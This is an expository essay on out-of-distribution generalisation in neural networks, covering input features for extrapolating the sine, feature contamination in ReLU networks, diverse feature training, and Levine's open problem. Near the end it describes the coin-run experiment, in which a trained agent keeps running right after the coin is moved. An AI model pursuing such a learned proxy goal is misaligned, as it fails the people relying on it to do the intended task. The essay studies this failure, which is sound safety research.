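Changing the inputs can make extrapolation much easier. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sin(x) between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. With x as the input, the average error was 155.9% of the average size of the sine, worse than always predicting zero. An otherwise identical network given sin x and cos x had an error of 0.3%. Both networks had errors of 0.3% in training.

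The networks could hardly have learned from the data alone which continuation was right. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine differs from it by less than 0.01 on the training range, but at 2π the polynomial is 11.9 and the sine is zero.

Aguilar and colleagues make this precise for noisy data. Suppose the labels come from one of two functions whose root mean squared difference on the training distribution is at most ε, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Given n examples, any method for choosing between the functions is right with probability at most

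Φ( √n ε/(2σ) )

for at least one of them, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that the two lists of expected labels are typically only about √n ε apart, so the noise hides the difference. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and n = 100, the limit is 60%, little better than a coin toss. Reaching 95% would take at least 4,300 examples. Cross-validation can't get around this, since it uses the same data. Labels from a narrow strip just outside the training range can help much more, because the two functions start to diverge there.

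The features sin x and cos x succeed because they map every input to a point on a circle, and the training inputs cover the whole circle even though they don't cover the full range of x. Choosing these features assumes that the function is periodic. The same predictions have an error of 99.8% when scored against the polynomial instead.

Pretrained models also depend on this choice. TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, had an error of 226.2% when given x and 0.1% when given the periodic features, with no change to its weights. TimesFM, a forecasting model, had an error of 8.9% without the periodic features, so its pretraining may have favoured periodic continuations.

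A model can fail to generalise out of distribution even with good features. A second experiment used the function x², with training inputs from 1 to 2 and test inputs from 2 to 10. Taking logarithms of both the input and the label makes the relation a straight line. Least squares on these logarithms had an error of 3.2%, while a neural network had an error of 83.3%. The logarithms of the test inputs still lie outside the training range, so the model has to extend the line beyond the training data, which the network failed to do.

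### Feature contamination

The failures so far involve inputs that training doesn't cover or a choice between rules that fit equally well. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can also fail when a simple linear rule works on both distributions and no feature is spurious.

Each input in the model is a weighted sum of many perpendicular feature vectors. The label y is 1 or −1. A core feature j has weight y·z_j and a background feature j has weight z_j, where each z_j is a random number between 0 and 1. The background is therefore independent of the label. At test time, only the background weights change, to values between −1 and 0. Training adjusts only the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network, using the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·h(x)), where h(x) is the network's output.

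During training, each of a large group of neurons comes to respond to one class. It is active on nearly all examples of that class and almost none of the other. An active neuron's weights move towards the inputs of its own class and away from those of the other. For background feature j, with mean weight μ_j, the net push is roughly proportional to

μ_j × [ P(active | own class) − P(active | other class) ].

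A linear neuron would respond to both classes, so the two terms would cancel and the background would average out. With a ReLU, the second probability is close to zero, so the neuron accumulates the background features along with the core ones. Zhang and colleagues call this feature contamination. They prove that it happens even with weight decay, and that a network without the ReLUs avoids it.

Suppose the core features add 1 to a neuron's input for its own class and −1 for the other, and the background adds 0.8. The neuron outputs 1.8 for its own class and 0 for the other. When the background changes sign, the neuron's output for its own class drops to 0.2. The core features still add 1 to the input, but much less of that contribution reaches the output.

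In the main theorem, the training hinge loss tends to zero but the OOD hinge loss does not, up to logarithmic factors. Hinge loss can be high even when the predicted class is right. In the example, if this neuron alone supplied the score, the loss would rise from 0 to 0.8 and the predicted class would still be right. With real variation between inputs, some would probably be misclassified too.

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the features of pretrained models such as CLIP, then trained linear probes on both sets of features. The copies did about as well as the originals in distribution. On OOD versions of ImageNet, the copies closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the pretrained ones, and they did worse still on wildlife photographs and DomainNet.

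This is striking because the networks had the right features as their training targets. But incomplete coverage could also cause it, because a linear copy that matches the original on a subspace S need not match it outside S. More specific evidence comes from a version of CIFAR-10 with red borders unrelated to the labels, where a network's learned features visibly picked up the colour. The copies' neurons also responded much more selectively to particular classes than those of untrained networks, and this selectivity decreased on OOD images.

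Zhang and colleagues conjecture that diverse pretraining keeps background features but gives them separate linear directions, so that a head can ignore them. In the contrastive features of Shen and colleagues, the directions for class and domain are nearly perpendicular, which fits the conjecture. Nobody has proved it for nonlinear networks.

### Training networks to learn more features

If it is hard to stop a network from learning unhelpful features, one can still try to make it learn the useful ones too. Yunis (*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, 2026) compares ways of training several networks whose features complement each other.

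The baseline trains the networks independently and joins their features. In OOD linear probing on images, it did much better than a single network with more parameters. A second method restricts the directions of the weight updates to make later networks learn something new, but it did no better than the baseline. A third method trains the networks to differ in which pairs of examples they represent as similar, and it did substantially better than the baseline.

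The advantage didn't extend to language modelling. None of the many variants Yunis tried had a lower OOD loss than independently trained networks, and neither did methods that gave more weight to words that a network had predicted wrongly or with high confidence. Part of this difference may arise because a new linear probe can use labels to choose among all the joined features, while a language-model ensemble combines predictions that each network has already made.

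### Levine's open problem

It can be hard to predict even which of two simple rules a trained nonlinear network will follow. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, turns this into a precise problem, based on an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When they moved it, the agent still ran to the right.

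Levine reduces the game to one dimension. A two-layer network learns to imitate perfect play by gradient descent on the logistic loss, and the coin's position is random in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over the random starting weights, that the network moves right when the coin is to the left. The answer should be a formula that depends on ε, on the network's width, and on how the state is encoded as numbers.

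For linear policies, there is already a theorem, and the encoding determines the outcome regardless of the starting weights. In a toy case, the policy sees two numbers, a coin signal (1 if the coin is to the right, −1 if it is to the left) and a constant s. If the coin is always to the right in training, every input is (1, s) and the correct move is always right. Gradient descent keeps increasing the weights in the direction (1, s), so the starting weights eventually stop mattering. When the coin is to the left, the score for moving right is then proportional to s² − 1, so the policy moves right, away from the coin, if s = 2 and goes to the coin if s = 0.5. If some training episodes have the coin on the left, the maximum-margin policy ignores the constant and follows the coin for any s.

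Levine notes that the standard infinite-width limits give the same answer as the linear theorem, provided training converges as the theorems about those limits assume. As of 13 September 2026, the problem was open for every finite width, even for two neurons and ε = 0. Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the problem, because it requires the width to grow with the number of features.

The toy case also shows why starting weights can matter in a small network. With s = 0.5, a ReLU neuron that training has aligned with (1, s) outputs zero when the coin is to the left. The move then depends on the other neuron. If that neuron was inactive on every training input, its gradient was always zero, and it still has its random initial weights.
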